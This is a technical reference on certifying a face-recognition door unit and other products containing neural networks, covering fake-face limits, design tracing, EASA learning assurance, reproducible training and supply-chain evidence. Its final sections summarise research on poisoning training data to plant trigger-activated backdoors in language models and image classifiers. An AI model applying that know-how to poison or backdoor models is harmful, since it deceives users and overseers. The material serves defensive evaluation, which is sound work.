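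### Fake faces, and where the precedent stops

Biometric standards call it a presentation attack when someone shows the sensor a printed photograph, a mask or a silicone finger. The two profiles handle these attacks differently. BSI's profile requires the product to distinguish genuine presentations from fakes of the types named in the Security Target, and it sets no permitted error rate. BSI departs from the full metric-based test method of ISO/IEC 30107-3 because it considers that method unsuitable for this kind of security certification.

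The Biometric iTC allows a device to accept at most 15 per cent of fakes if the developer claims the lowest level of fake detection, and at most 7 per cent at higher levels. The limit applies to each type of fake separately. Otherwise, a device that rejected every fake of three types but accepted 28 per cent of the fourth would pass with an average of 7 per cent.

There is a good argument for BSI's reluctance. A laboratory can draw a sample from a population of strangers, but there is no such population of fakes, so the measured rate depends on how well the laboratory makes its masks. However, if a requirement sets no rate, it is unclear how a single accepted fake should affect the verdict. A rate for each named type of fake is more usable, provided that nobody reads it as a limit on what a skilled attacker can achieve.

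The phone limits would be too generous for a data centre. If the door unit accepted 7 per cent of printed photographs and allowed three independent attempts, a stranger with a stolen badge and a photograph would get in with a probability of 1 − 0.93³, or about 20 per cent.

The biometric precedent also falls well short of high assurance. The archived profiles list EAL2 with additions, or the "basic" and "medium" grades of an old American scale. BSI's current profile is based on EAL2 but omits the vulnerability analysis. The laboratory tests a predefined set of fakes, and BSI states that the evaluation deliberately ignores attackers who try something different or innovative. BSI considers the profile suitable where assurance about basic functionality is enough. EAL5, by contrast, requires resistance to attackers with moderate attack potential, who would invent new kinds of masks.

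BSI's profile is otherwise the closest match for the door unit, because it covers biometric systems that control access to a physical or logical "portal". But it leaves control of the portal out of scope, so the code that releases the lock would need its own requirements. It also assumes that the lighting is suitable and that nobody can bypass the camera by technical means, such as feeding a stored picture into the cable. The Security Target has to state the acceptable range of lighting, so the buyer can check the lighting on site. A standard for detecting fed-in pictures, ISO/IEC 25456, was at an early stage in spring 2025, according to ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 27/WG 3's *LS to CCUF March 2025* (2025).

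The phone module has a different limit, because its developers wrote it for unlocking a device after the owner has entered a password or PIN at start-up. They leave payments, banking and other sensitive services to a separate profile at a higher assurance level, and a data centre door belongs with those services. However, the 2026 draft includes add-on modules for stronger levels of fake detection, which it ties to higher attack potential, so this gap may narrow.

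Face recognition is also easy to write a requirement for, because whether the person at the door owns the badge is a plain fact, and strangers' faces do not change in response to earlier test results. Malware writers, however, rewrite their programs to get past detectors, so an error rate that a laboratory measured on last year's samples may be a poor estimate of the rate on this year's. The biometric approach therefore transfers best to models that work on a stable population.

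### Forms that a requirement can take

Biometric profiles mostly state requirements as limits on error rates. Other forms of requirement suit other kinds of claim, but they all need to include a description of the test. *Rethinking Certification for Trustworthy Machine Learning-Based Applications* (Anisetti, Ardagna and colleagues, 2023) explains why. For conventional software, a certifier can define confidentiality first and decide later how to check it, but "robust" has no agreed meaning for a model until someone specifies how to create the altered inputs that the model must withstand.

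**A limit on an error rate over a stated population.** Let *s* be the score for a picture and a stored face, and *t* the threshold. For the door unit, the requirement is

Pr(*s* ≥ *t* | the two faces belong to different people) ≤ 1/1,000.

The probability depends on whom the laboratory counts as a possible stranger, and a component can meet a limit set for the whole population while admitting one group far too often. Suppose that 1 per cent of strangers closely resemble the badge holder and get in on 5 per cent of attempts, while everyone else gets in on 0.05 per cent. The overall rate is 0.01 × 0.05 + 0.99 × 0.0005 = 0.000995, just within the limit, but a thief who picks a badge with a photograph that looks like them has a 1 in 20 chance of getting in.

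Average accuracy, the share of all decisions that are correct, is much worse as a security requirement because it also depends on who happens to use the door. If *g* is the share of attempts by genuine badge holders, then

accuracy = *g* × (1 − false reject rate) + (1 − *g*) × (1 − false accept rate).

If badge holders make 999 of every 1,000 attempts to enter, an access-control unit that opens for everybody is 99.9 per cent accurate but has a false accept rate of 100 per cent. An attacker can also repeat any input the model gets wrong, however rare that input is in ordinary use.

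**A limit over a stated set of input changes.** The developer defines a set *D* of changes, for example all those that make each pixel lighter or darker by at most 2 of 256 steps. The requirement then limits the share of strangers for whom any change in the set would open the door:

Pr(some change *d* in *D* gives *s* ≥ *t* | different people) ≤ *ε*,

where *ε* is the permitted rate. Attackers may search for the worst change, so this form suits security better than an error rate on unaltered pictures. Testing can find a harmful change, but only a proof can show that none exists. The pass marks for MindSpore resemble this form, except that they count only the changes that a particular attack tool finds.

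The requirement's weakness is that it covers only the changes in the set. A stranger wearing patterned glasses changes a few pixels by a lot, which falls outside the example set, so the model could give any result and still meet the requirement. A developer can also make the requirement easy to meet by choosing a tiny set. The buyer therefore needs a reason to believe that the changes in the set are the ones an attacker at this door could make.

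**A property that must hold for every input.** In general form, the requirement reads

for every input *x*, *P*(*x*, *f*(*x*)) is true,

where *f*(*x*) is the output and *P* is a condition that a program can check. This is the strongest form, and it allows no error rate at all. An example is that the lock stays closed whenever the score is not a valid number. This is a real hazard, because faulty arithmetic in a network can produce the special value "not a number", and in most programming languages any test of whether that value is below a threshold comes out false. Code that rejects scores below the threshold and opens the door otherwise would then let the stranger in.

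The form cannot express the claim that matters most for the data centre, because nobody has a formula for determining whose face an array of pixels shows. If one existed, the developer could program it directly and would not need to train a network.

**A requirement on the training data.** Here the condition applies to the data set *T* from which the network learned:

*C*(*T*) is true,

where *C* might be that every picture has a recorded source, or that a named tool finds no poisoned examples in the set. A laboratory can often check such conditions completely, because the data set is finite. Unfortunately, good data does not guarantee good behaviour. In the Common Criteria this is also not a functional requirement, because it concerns the making of the product. The developer has to write it as an additional assurance requirement.

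### Two proposals for AI products in general

Anisetti and colleagues combine several of these forms in a certification scheme. They describe a conventional certificate as resting on a property, a target and a method of collecting evidence. For a product with a learned component, they propose a separate set of these three elements for the training data, the training process and the finished model. Their worked example is a neural network that detects malware from performance measurements, and the property is robustness against attackers who disguise their programs while the detector is in use.

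| Target | Requirement | Finding | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training data | No poisoned samples | None found | Pass |
| Training process | Uses two named hardening techniques | Uses neither | Fail |
| Model | Detects more than 95 per cent of disguised malicious programs | Detects none | Fail |

The example shows the risk of relying on training-data requirements, because the detector missed every disguised program even though its training data passed. The scheme allows a certifier to issue a separate certificate for each part that passes. A certificate for this training data would be correct, but the detector's owner could not learn from it whether the detector works under attack. The pass also depends on the tool that searched for poisoned samples, which may overlook some.

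The requirement on the training process has a different problem, which is that it prescribes a method. A developer could use both hardening techniques and still produce a weak model, or reach the 95 per cent by other means and fail the requirement. Anisetti and colleagues value this part mainly because the missing techniques explain the model's failure, which would help a developer decide what to repair. A high-assurance evaluation would need more, because the scheme does not grade an attacker's effort.

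*Agnostic AI Protection Profile in the Era of the EU AI Act*, presented at the Common Criteria conference (ICCC) in Rome on 1 October 2026, proposes a modular Protection Profile that does not depend on a particular type of machine learning. Evaluators would carry out vulnerability analysis and traditional penetration testing directed at the AI-specific assets defined in the draft European standard prEN 18282, whereas other work on AI security concentrates on fooling the model itself.

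This is practical because laboratories already know how to do penetration testing. If the weights count as one of those assets, an evaluator could try to replace the door unit's weights through the update function, without anyone having to decide what the network should output for a given face. But a network with perfectly protected weights can still mistake one person for another, so while a profile of this kind could supply many of the door unit's requirements, the developer would still have to add the limit on wrong acceptances.

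### Four requirements for the door

For a boundary around the whole unit, the developer could write one requirement in each form.

| Requirement | How the laboratory checks it | Checkable at high assurance? |
|---|---|---|
| **Strangers.** The unit accepts at most 1 in 1,000 attempts by strangers who present another person's badge and their own face. It rejects at most 1 in 20 attempts by badge holders. | Trials with people at the unit | No |
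| **Fakes.** The unit accepts at most 1 in 100 presentations of each of these: a printed photograph, a picture on a tablet, a paper mask, a silicone mask. | Trials with fakes of each type | No |
| **Lock rules.** For every picture and every score, the lock stays closed unless the badge is valid and unblocked and the score is a valid number at or above the threshold. The controller blocks a badge after three failures. | Design and code review, tests, mathematical model | Yes |
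| **Training data.** A signed list gives the source of every training picture, and nobody on the list takes part in the trials. | Comparison of the list with the files and the trial records | In part |

The requirement on strangers needs to define the population it covers. The developer could choose adults of working age who are not close relatives of the badge holder, under the lighting that the installation guide permits. The limit should apply separately to groups by age, sex and skin tone, so that a good average does not hide poor results for one group. Excluding close relatives makes the requirement achievable, but it then does not cover an employee's sister, who might get in with a borrowed badge. The Security Target has to state this exclusion so that the data centre can decide whether to accept it. The two sides should settle these points before the trials, because changing the population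 later may make the results useless.

A laboratory can measure this error rate equally well in an EAL2 or an EAL5 evaluation. The answer in the table is "no" because EAL5 also requires design evidence that explains the behaviour, which a measured rate does not provide.

The limit of 1 in 100 for fakes is stricter than the limit for phones, and it keeps the chance of success in three attempts to about 3 per cent. It covers only four types of fake. The developer can claim this at a lower assurance level, but an EAL5 evaluator would have to look for a fifth type.

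The lock rules hold whatever the network does, so a laboratory can check them without knowing anything about faces. The developer can express them with the ordinary access-control requirements in Part 2 of the standard, and the code that enforces them is short.

The training-data requirement keeps the trials from understating the error rate. If a test stranger's pictures were among the training data, the network would have learned to tell that person apart from others, and the measured error rate would be lower than the true one. The laboratory can check the whole signed list against the files, but it cannot be as certain that the names and sources on the list are true, because that depends on the records of whoever collected the pictures.

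## Design evidence: tracing requirements into a system that contains a model

A laboratory can measure how often the door unit admits strangers, but at EAL5 and above it also has to establish from the developer's design documents why the unit keeps them out. This is routine for the code around the neural network, but there is no accepted kind of design document that shows why the network itself rejects strangers. Most proposed substitutes come from aviation.

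### The chain from requirement to code

The documents in ADV, the Common Criteria's class for design evidence, describe the same product in increasing detail. The functional specification lists every interface through which a person or device can reach the security functions. On the door unit, these include the badge reader, the camera, the administrators' screen and the update function. The design document divides the product into subsystems and modules and gives the purpose of each module, and the source code provides the most detail. A separate security architecture description explains why an attacker cannot tamper with the security functions or bypass them. EAL6 adds a mathematical model, which the developer uses to prove that selected security rules hold in every state the product can reach.

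A trace links these documents. One lock rule requires the controller to block a badge after three failed attempts. The functional specification links this rule to the badge reader, where attempts arrive, and to the administrators' screen, where a guard can unblock a badge. The design document assigns the rule to a module that counts failures. In the source code, one short function adds 1 to the count and saves it before the controller checks anything else, so a thief cannot avoid the count by cutting the power after a wrong attempt. An evaluator can read that function in a few minutes and compare it with the rule.

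Evaluators follow the trace in both directions. They check that some code meets each requirement and that every piece of code traces back to a requirement. The second check matters at least as much for security. If the controller has a function that opens the lock when it receives a service code, and no requirement leads to that function, the evaluator has found either a forgotten test aid or a back door.

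Aviation authorities work in much the same way. According to Military & Aerospace Electronics' *What it will take to certify AI for commercial aviation*, developers must connect software behaviour to documented requirements and show by testing that the software satisfies each one. DO-178C, the standard for airborne software, puts heavy emphasis on this tracing. *Approach Towards Semi-Automated Certification for Low Criticality ML-Enabled Airborne Applications* (Sridhar, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) adds that this tracing is often hard in practice, even for conventional programs.

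### Where the chain breaks

The requirement to keep strangers out starts down the same path as the rule on blocked badges, but it cannot reach the end.

| Step | Blocking a badge after three failures | Keeping strangers out |
|---|---|---|
| Interface | Badge reader, administrators' screen | Badge reader, camera |
| Module | Failure counter | Face-matching network |
| Implementation | One short function | General inference code and a file of weights |
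| What a reviewer can conclude | A badge stops working after three failures | The unit multiplies and adds as designed |

A developer could formally complete the trace by stating that the whole weights file meets the requirement, but this would be useless to an evaluator because practically every weight affects every score, and no single weight or layer is dedicated to rejecting strangers.

The developer can describe the network's structure exactly, down to the arithmetic in each layer, and this description might well pass as semiformal. But a network that works and a network that admits everybody can have the same structure and so the same description. The standard requires the evaluator to determine that the design meets all the functional requirements accurately and completely, which the evaluator can't do from this description.

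The upward check fails too. Someone who tampered with the training could have made the network accept anyone who wears a particular pair of glasses. An evaluator could spot such an exception in source code as a function that no requirement calls for, but the weights contain nothing comparable to spot.

In conventional development, engineers refine a requirement into smaller ones until a programmer can implement them. For a learned component, the training data takes the place of these smaller requirements. In a model that compares pictures of people, for example, each labelled pair acts as a small requirement, such as "these are different people, so the score must be low". NASA researchers Agogino, Brat and colleagues (2024) find in *Recommendations on Evidence and Process for Certification of Learning-enabled Components in Aerospace Systems* that developers cannot readily trace requirements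 into such data for perception tasks. Tracing is easier when the inputs are a few measured quantities, such as airspeed and altitude, because each input corresponds to a known flight condition.

Agogino and colleagues also describe attempts to restore the trace. One method searches the network for internal patterns that correspond to a feature people can name, then rewrites the requirement in terms of those patterns so that a tool can check it. This may suit a network that detects runways, which have edges and markings, but it is less promising for faces, because nobody can list the features that make two pictures show the same person. Another suggestion is to end the network with a step people can follow, such as a comparison with stored examples. The door unit already does this by using ordinary code to compare two lists of numbers. An evaluator can follow that comparison but still not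 know why the network produced those lists.

### Learning assurance

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) takes a different approach, which it calls learning assurance. The developer shows that it controlled every step that produced the weights, instead of explaining the weights themselves. EASA described this process in Issue 02 of its concept paper on machine learning (March 2024).

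Engineers often draw conventional development as a V, with requirements and design running down the left side to the code, and tests running up the right. EASA draws a W because a learned component goes through this sequence twice. The developer first trains and tests the network on its own computers, then converts it to run in the product and tests it again. For the door unit, the steps would be roughly as follows.

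1. The developer derives requirements for the learned component from those for the whole unit. It also defines the operational design domain, the range of conditions in which the component has to work, such as brightness, distance from the camera and angle of the head. It traces these conditions to conditions at the real entrance where it can.
2. It sets quality requirements for the data, collects and labels pictures, and divides them into separate sets for training, tuning and testing.
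3. It chooses a type of network and the training settings, then trains and tunes the network.
4. It tests the trained network on the pictures it held back. This is the middle peak of the W.
5. It converts the network into a form that runs on the unit's processor.
6. It repeats the tests on the converted network, installs it in the unit, and checks the result against the requirements from step 1.

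The records from these steps form a new chain, from requirements to conditions, pictures, training run and test results. A laboratory can check the data and the training run as part of the implementation evidence. The chain helps an evaluator find unsupported claims. For example, if the domain includes weak light but the data contains no dim pictures, the developer has no basis for claiming that the door works at night. But even a perfect set of records shows only that the developer worked carefully, and does not explain any particular score.

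EASA also covers requirements that arise during development. Suppose tests show that the network mistakes one person for another in dim light, and the developer adds a rule that the unit does not match faces below a certain brightness. The data centre never asked for this rule, so it traces to no higher-level requirement. EASA calls it a derived requirement and expects the developer to validate it and report it to the people responsible for the safety assessment of the whole system. The rule also lets an attacker lock out the staff by switching off a lamp. In a Common Criteria evaluation, the developer would have to revisit the Security Target to account for the rule.

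EASA does not yet treat learning assurance as sufficient for the most critical functions. Aviation grades airborne software from level A, where a failure could be catastrophic, to level E, where it has no effect on safety. In Issue 02, EASA said it would at first accept learned components only below levels A and B, because its operational experience was limited and some of the hardest objectives lacked accepted methods. Aviation levels do not convert into Common Criteria levels, but EASA set its limit in much the same place as this reference does, below the grades that demand the deepest evidence.

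The guidance is still developing. In a paper for a September conference of aviation directors, EASA (2026) lists a formal November 2025 proposal for detailed specifications on AI trustworthiness and a June 2026 Proposed Issue 03 of the concept paper. Issue 03 adds reinforcement learning and advanced automation, and comments on it were due by 12 August, according to EASA's announcement. Ryan (2026), in *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit*, reports that the regulator is moving towards requirements for specific domains. EASA says that certification projects already apply its first two concept papers through special conditions, which are extra requirements an authority sets for a novel product.

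### The industry standard, AMLAS and NASA's list

EASA's objectives state what a developer has to show, and the agency looks to industry standards for agreed ways of showing it. The main candidate is ED-324, which covers the development and assurance of aeronautical systems that use machine learning. The European standards body EUROCAE is writing it jointly with SAE International, which will publish the same text as ARP6983.

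Publication of ED-324 has slipped repeatedly. An older EUROCAE page gave a target of 31 December 2025. EUROCAE (2025) opened the draft for public comment on 1 August 2025. The committee's slides from the same month, SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), gave a target of June 2026. In late October 2026, EUROCAE's *WG-114* page still listed ED-324 as a draft, with a target of 31 December 2026. The supporting information and use cases are not due until June 2027. The door's developer could use ideas from the draft but could not yet claim conformity with a published standard.

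AMLAS (Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems), published in 2021 by Hawkins and colleagues at the University of York, addresses similar topics in the form of an argument. Its six stages are defining the scope, setting requirements for the learned component, managing data, training the model, verifying it, and deploying it. At each stage, the developer produces evidence and part of a safety case explaining why that evidence is good enough. For the door unit, the developer would have to justify, at the requirements stage, translating "keep strangers out" into a limit on the scores of different people's pictures. The verification stage uses data that the people who trained the model have not seen.

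AMLAS fits well with the security cases that this reference recommends, because a reviewer can see and challenge each inference. An EASA-style list of completed objectives is more likely to hide that reasoning. However, a tidy argument may still rest on poor evidence, and AMLAS does not define levels of examination like those of the Common Criteria. It also starts from the safety requirements of the whole system, so if a developer overlooked masks when listing the hazards, the later stages would not reveal the omission.

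Agogino and colleagues, writing for regulators and standards committees, list the minimum kinds of evidence a certification would need. The list covers the operating context, requirements, data, model performance, architecture, and verification results. They concentrate on networks that stop learning before deployment, like the one in the door unit. They deliberately leave open how much evidence is enough for a given level of criticality, so their report does not give a laboratory a pass mark.

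Sridhar and colleagues offer a pass mark for airborne functions whose failure has only minor effects. They score each activity in development, verification, quality assurance and configuration management, and combine the scores into a weighted total out of 100. A total of 80 or more counts as "strong assurance". But high scores in some processes can make up for missing work in another. With equal weights, a component that scored 100 for three of the processes and 40 for the fourth would reach 85. The Common Criteria does not allow this, because a product has to meet every requirement in its package.

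### What changes when an adversary causes the failure

Safety engineers mostly worry about faults, unusual weather and human error, which occur at rates a developer can estimate. EASA suggests estimating the failure rate in use from the measured error plus a margin for the difference between test data and real inputs, but cautions that such errors are averages. An average is a poor guide to failures under attack, because an attacker can trigger a rare error repeatedly.

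A safety case treats an input from outside the operational design domain as an accident, and the developer adds a monitor to catch it. But an attacker leaves the domain on purpose and can adjust the picture until the monitor accepts it. EASA notes that monitoring the limits of the domain is fairly simple for a few measured quantities but much harder for images. The door unit can check brightness with a few lines of code, but to check whether a picture shows a live, uncovered face, it would probably need a second trained model, which would raise the same problem as the first.

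Safety engineers also often rely on redundancy. If two face-matching networks each accept 1 stranger in 1,000 and their errors are independent, both accept the same stranger only once in a million attempts. EASA tells developers to check that the errors are uncorrelated. Even if they are uncorrelated for ordinary strangers, a good mask of the badge holder may fool both networks at once. A PIN is a better second check because it doesn't depend on faces, though a thief who watches the badge holder at the door may get both the PIN and a photograph.

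EASA's concept paper covers attacks including altered inputs, data poisoning and "oracle" attacks, in which the attacker sends many inputs and studies the outputs. The developer has to identify the risks, choose countermeasures and verify that they work, but only for risks that affect safety. EUROCAE plans a separate report on information security, which is also still a draft. Sridhar and colleagues leave adversarial scenarios out of their robustness tests.

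A developer who uses learning assurance in a Common Criteria evaluation therefore has to extend it. Step 1 has to include the attacker's goals and abilities. From step 2 on, the developer has to show who could have changed the pictures, the training program or the weights. The tests in steps 4 and 6 need both a sample of ordinary inputs and people who try to break the component. Because of oracle attacks, the unit should also show the same red light for every refusal and never display the score.

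The trace remains incomplete even with these additions. EASA says that no generally recognised protection has proved effective in all cases, and warns that protections for a learned component may lose effectiveness faster than those for ordinary aviation technology. It therefore advises developers to design systems that fail safely and securely under unforeseen attacks.

### Conventional code around the model

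One way to follow this advice is to surround the model with ordinary code that limits what a wrong output can do. Agogino and colleagues call this pattern runtime assurance. A monitor watches the learned component and, if it detects a violation, switches control to a simpler fallback that engineers have verified by conventional means. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues, 2026) builds a research agenda for vehicles and robots around the same idea. It argues that developers should assure the whole system, because a model's good benchmark results do not establish that the system around it behaves correctly. The agenda proposes future work, not a tested method, but the pattern is much older than today's models.

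The pattern suits a door better than an aircraft, because a door can fall back to a closed lock and a guard with a key. An aircraft has to keep flying after the switch, so its fallback itself needs a good deal of assurance.

In the version of the unit with a keypad, the controller obeys one fixed rule. With *s* again for the score and *t* for the threshold, the lock opens only if

the badge is valid and not blocked, **and** the PIN is correct, **and** *s* is a valid number with *s* ≥ *t*.

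To prove this, the developer models the controller as a small state machine that tracks each badge's failure count, whether each badge is blocked, and whether the lock is open. Only one event opens the lock, and the developer proves that this event can occur only if all the conditions hold. The proof treats the score as an arbitrary value, so the result holds for every possible score and therefore for every network, including one that an attacker has swapped in.

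With any network, a stranger who has to guess a random PIN therefore still has a 1 in 10,000 chance of success per attempt and a 3 in 10,000 chance before the controller blocks the badge.

Writing the rule this precisely also exposes a weakness in the limit on attempts. For convenience, a designer might let a successful entry reset the count of failures. A thief who copies a badge instead of stealing it could then try two PINs every night, because the owner's entry each morning would clear the count. After 250 working days, the thief would have tried 500 of the 10,000 PINs and had a 5 per cent chance of success. The developer can prevent this by allowing only a guard to clear the count, although this gives the guard more work.

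Conflicts between rules appear in the same way. Agogino and colleagues recommend checking that formal requirements are realizable, meaning that for every input some response satisfies them all. The fire code may require the lock to release when the alarm sounds. If the alarm sounds when nobody has shown a badge, no response satisfies both that rule and the opening rule. The developer has to add an exception and state it in the Security Target, since anyone who can set off the alarm can then open the door.

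The proof covers the controller only if the learned component cannot interfere with it. Agogino and colleagues want monitors that do not disturb the component they watch. Security also requires that the component cannot disturb the monitor, which is why the design has a separate processor and a narrow channel for the score.

Zheng and colleagues propose describing such a channel in a contract that states the component's assumptions about its surroundings and what its outputs should look like. When those assumptions fail, the component should report "unknown" instead of outputting a guess. For the door, the contract could require one score per attempt, marked with the attempt's number so that nobody can replay an earlier score. The controller can check the score's format, number and timing, but not whether the score is right.

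| Claim about the door with a keypad | Provable without trusting the model? |
|---|---|
| Without a valid, unblocked badge, the lock stays closed (except during a fire alarm) | Yes |
| A stranger with a badge but no knowledge of its PIN succeeds in at most 1 in 10,000 attempts | Yes, if PINs are random |
| No score can unblock a badge or change the threshold | Yes, if the separation holds |
| A stranger with a badge and its PIN succeeds in at most 1 in 1,000 attempts | No |
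| The log shows which badge opened the door | Yes |
| The log shows which person came in | No |
| The door opens for staff who do everything right | No |

### Does this certify only the enclosure?

Critics can object that this approach certifies the system around the model but leaves the model itself as uncertain as before. With the keypad, the proof would still hold if the developer replaced the network with a program that always returned the highest score. The certificate gives the buyer no reason to pay for face recognition, yet the maker could still advertise a "certified face-recognition door", much as Clavister did with its "AI-powered" firewall software.

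The objection is correct about the model, but the data centre asked for a door that keeps strangers out, and the developer can prove a claim about the door without proving anything about the network. Engineers regularly build dependable systems from parts they do not fully trust. The certificate is not misleading as long as the developer states plainly in the Security Target that it makes no claim about the accuracy of face matching. The network may still stop many intruders in practice. If it accepts 1 ordinary stranger in 1,000, independently of the PIN, a thief who guesses the PIN has about a 1 in 10 million chance of getting in per attempt. The developer can publish that figure as a test result and keep it out of the high-assurance claim.

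This reply works only where conventional code has something independent to check, such as the PIN for the door. A malware detector has no equivalent, because the product's purpose is to provide the model's own judgement about whether a file is dangerous. Code around the detector can stop it from deleting system files or crashing the computer, but it cannot catch malware that the detector misses.

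The door has the same limit when a thief has both the badge and the PIN, for example after watching an employee enter the PIN and then stealing the badge. The network is then the only part of the unit that can keep the thief out, and the proof about the controller does not cover that case. If the data centre considers such a thief likely, it needs evidence about the network itself, starting with the data and training run that produced its weights.

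## Implementation evidence: training data, training runs and the weights that ship

In a conventional product, implementation evidence starts with source code that a reviewer can read. Reviewers cannot read a model's weights in the same way, so the developer has to supply evidence about the data and training runs that produced them.

### From source code to weights

From EAL4 upwards, an evaluator normally receives the source code of the security functions, a description of the build tools, and a configuration list of every item in the product and its version. The evaluator also checks that the build under test is the one the developer will ship. According to Patel, developers often have trouble with this check because their documents give a version number but do not connect it to the firmware image they delivered for testing. A build that changes during the evaluation can invalidate weeks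 of recorded tests.

Each of these items has a counterpart in a learned component.

| Conventional product | Learned component | What the evaluator learns from it |
|---|---|---|
| Source code | Training pictures with their origin and labels, training program, settings | What the developer meant the network to learn |
| Third-party library | Base model, a network that another company trained and the developer trains further | Often little more than its name |
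| Compiler and its options | Training software, hardware, random seed | Whether a second run would give the same weights |
| Compiled program | Weights | Which network is on the test bench |
| Packaging for the device | Compression for the unit's processor | Whether the tests used the form that ships |
| Runtime software | Inference software | How the unit computes a score |

The random seed is a number that determines all the training program's random choices, such as the starting weights and the order of the pictures. Compression usually means storing each weight with fewer digits so that the network fits on a small processor. This changes the scores slightly, so the laboratory has to test the compressed network.

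An evaluator can review the training program and the inference software like any other code. To check that a program came from the stated source code, an evaluator can often compile the code again and compare the files. Repeating a training run is a less reliable check on the weights, because it often produces different weights even when the developer has been honest.

### Why training runs differ

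Computers round the result of almost every calculation, so the order of additions can change the total. Suppose a computer keeps three significant digits. Adding 4 to 1,000 gives 1,004, which it rounds to 1,000, and adding another 4 gives 1,000 again. If it adds the two 4s first, it gets 1,008, which it rounds to 1,010. Graphics processors (GPUs), on which developers train most networks, split long sums among thousands of small units and combine the parts in an order that depends on the chip and the software.

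*OPEN-1B* (Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues, 2026) lists further causes. Chips differ in whether they round once or twice when they multiply and add, and some treat extremely small numbers as zero. Random number generators from different makers produce different sequences from the same seed. Changing the number of machines can also change the order in which the network sees its data.

These differences start in the last digits and grow during training. *Reproducible by Seed?* (2026) cites work by Summers and Dinneen in which changing a single bit of the starting weights led to a very different final network. A tolerance such as "the weights agree to within 1 per cent" is useless because two honestly conducted runs could fail it.

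A developer can make two more sensible claims. One is exact repetition, meaning that the same program, data and seed give identical weights on a named type of machine with named software versions. Training software offers deterministic settings for this, but *EigenAI* (2026), a company's paper, warns that they cover only some operations. The other claim is statistical. The developer could train the door's network five times with different seeds and show that all five networks stay within the limits of 1 in 1,000 for strangers and 1 in 20 for badge holders. That is good evidence that the method works reliably, but not that the product's weights came from it, because a tampered-with network can have the same error rates.

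Exact repetition of a training run is therefore more useful to a security evaluator, and it is becoming practical. *Taming Bitwise Behavior in GPU Kernels with Tensor Core* (2026) describes the training system of DeepSeek-V4, a large language model, as deterministic from end to end. It also reports that fixing the order of additions in software for running language models reduces the speed of matrix multiplication by about 20 per cent.

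Repeating a run exactly on different types of hardware takes more computing time. Donaghy and colleagues at the company Gensyn trained a language model with 1.6 billion weights so that an auditor can replay any single training step on one ordinary computer and get the same bits. Training took 29.5 days on six machines with eight GPUs each, at roughly a fifth of the speed of standard software. The arithmetic library is proprietary, so a laboratory would want to examine it before relying on a match.

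Replaying single steps is a form of sampling, so it can miss tampering that affects only a few steps. The Gensyn run processed 400 billion tokens (fragments of text), or about 85,000 steps at its main batch size. If the trainer had added undeclared text to 250 of those steps, an auditor who replayed 1,000 steps at random would have a 95 per cent chance of including at least one of them. If the trainer had tampered with a single step, the chance would be just over 1 per cent. The laboratory should repeat the whole training run for the door's network on the same type of machine, which is probably feasible because the network is much smaller than a language model.

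### What hashes and signatures show

A hash is a short fingerprint computed from a file. Changing one bit of the file changes the hash, and nobody knows a practical way to make a second file with the same hash. If the certification report prints the hash of the door's weights, the laboratory, the scheme and the data centre can each confirm that they have the same network. This solves the problem that Patel describes. Hashing is easier for weights than for many other parts of a product because weights are usually one file.

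A digital signature also identifies who approved the file. The developer signs the weights with a secret key, and the unit rejects any weights without a valid signature. A thief who reaches the update function therefore cannot load their own network without the key.

Neither signing the weights nor hashing the list of training pictures shows how the weights were produced. A developer can sign a poisoned network as easily as a clean one. Hashing the list stops anyone from changing it unnoticed afterwards, but doesn't show that it was complete or truthful. Donaghy and colleagues write that a single final hash proves that training went exactly as declared, but this is true only once auditors have collectively replayed every step. Even then, the declared data may itself be poisoned.

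### Poisoned training data

An attacker who poisons training data usually wants to plant a backdoor. The network then behaves normally until an input contains a particular trigger, such as a phrase in a text or a pattern in a picture.

Researchers used to assume that an attacker had to control a fixed share of the data, which would make large training sets hard to poison. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested this assumption in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, a joint study by Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute. They trained 72 language models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion weights, and hid 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents in the training text. The documents were meant to make a model write gibberish after a trigger phrase. The attack failed with 100 documents but worked with 250 at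 every model size, although the largest models had trained on more than twenty times as much clean text as the smallest. For the largest models, those 250 documents made up 0.00016 per cent of the training text.

Later training on clean data does not reliably remove such a flaw. Souly and colleagues found that clean training slowly weakened a different flaw, which made a model switch from English to German. *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (2026) reports that a flaw introduced by a data set with 0.1 per cent poisoned data survived three further stages of clean training in models with 1.7 and 4 billion weights. Before those stages, the poisoned models' average benchmark score was within one point of the clean model's at every size.

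Image classifiers show the same pattern in a simpler setting. *Empirical Evaluation of Data Poisoning Attacks in Supervised Learning* (2026) reports experiments on small pictures of digits and clothes, with 5 to 20 per cent of the training data poisoned. The trigger worked in at least 96.7 per cent of cases, and accuracy on ordinary pictures of clothes fell by at most 3.3 percentage points. Randomly wrong labels visibly reduced ordinary accuracy, so a developer would be more likely to notice them.

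These experiments undermine the argument that a million good pictures will cancel out the effect of a few bad ones. However, none of them used a face-matching network, and the figure of 250 may not hold in other settings.

*Two Sides of the Same Coin* (2026) presents a defence that isolates poisoned pictures during training. With 20 per cent of the data poisoned, it cut the success rate of four well-known attacks to below 2 per cent, with a small loss of accuracy. Developers should run such a tool, but the evidence that it works covers only known attacks, mostly with far more poison than 250 pictures in a million.

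Checking a sample by hand does not rule out poisoning either. If 250 of a million training pictures are poisoned, a reviewer who looks at 1,000 random ones has about a 22 per cent chance of seeing at least one. Looking at 12,000 is feasible and raises the chance to 95 per cent, but this helps only if the reviewer can recognise a poisoned picture on sight. An ordinary photograph with the wrong label would pass.

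Evidence of origin therefore has to cover every picture. The developer should record where each one came from, who labelled it, and who added it to the set, and a second person should have to approve each addition. Pictures from the open web are the hardest to defend, because an outsider can publish 250 of them and wait for the developer to collect them. The developer could photograph paid volunteers instead, but the collection would be smaller and less varied, and the network's error rate would probably rise.

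### Flaws that inspection cannot find

Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) proved in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* that, for some networks, the laboratory cannot feasibly find a planted flaw by analysing the weights.

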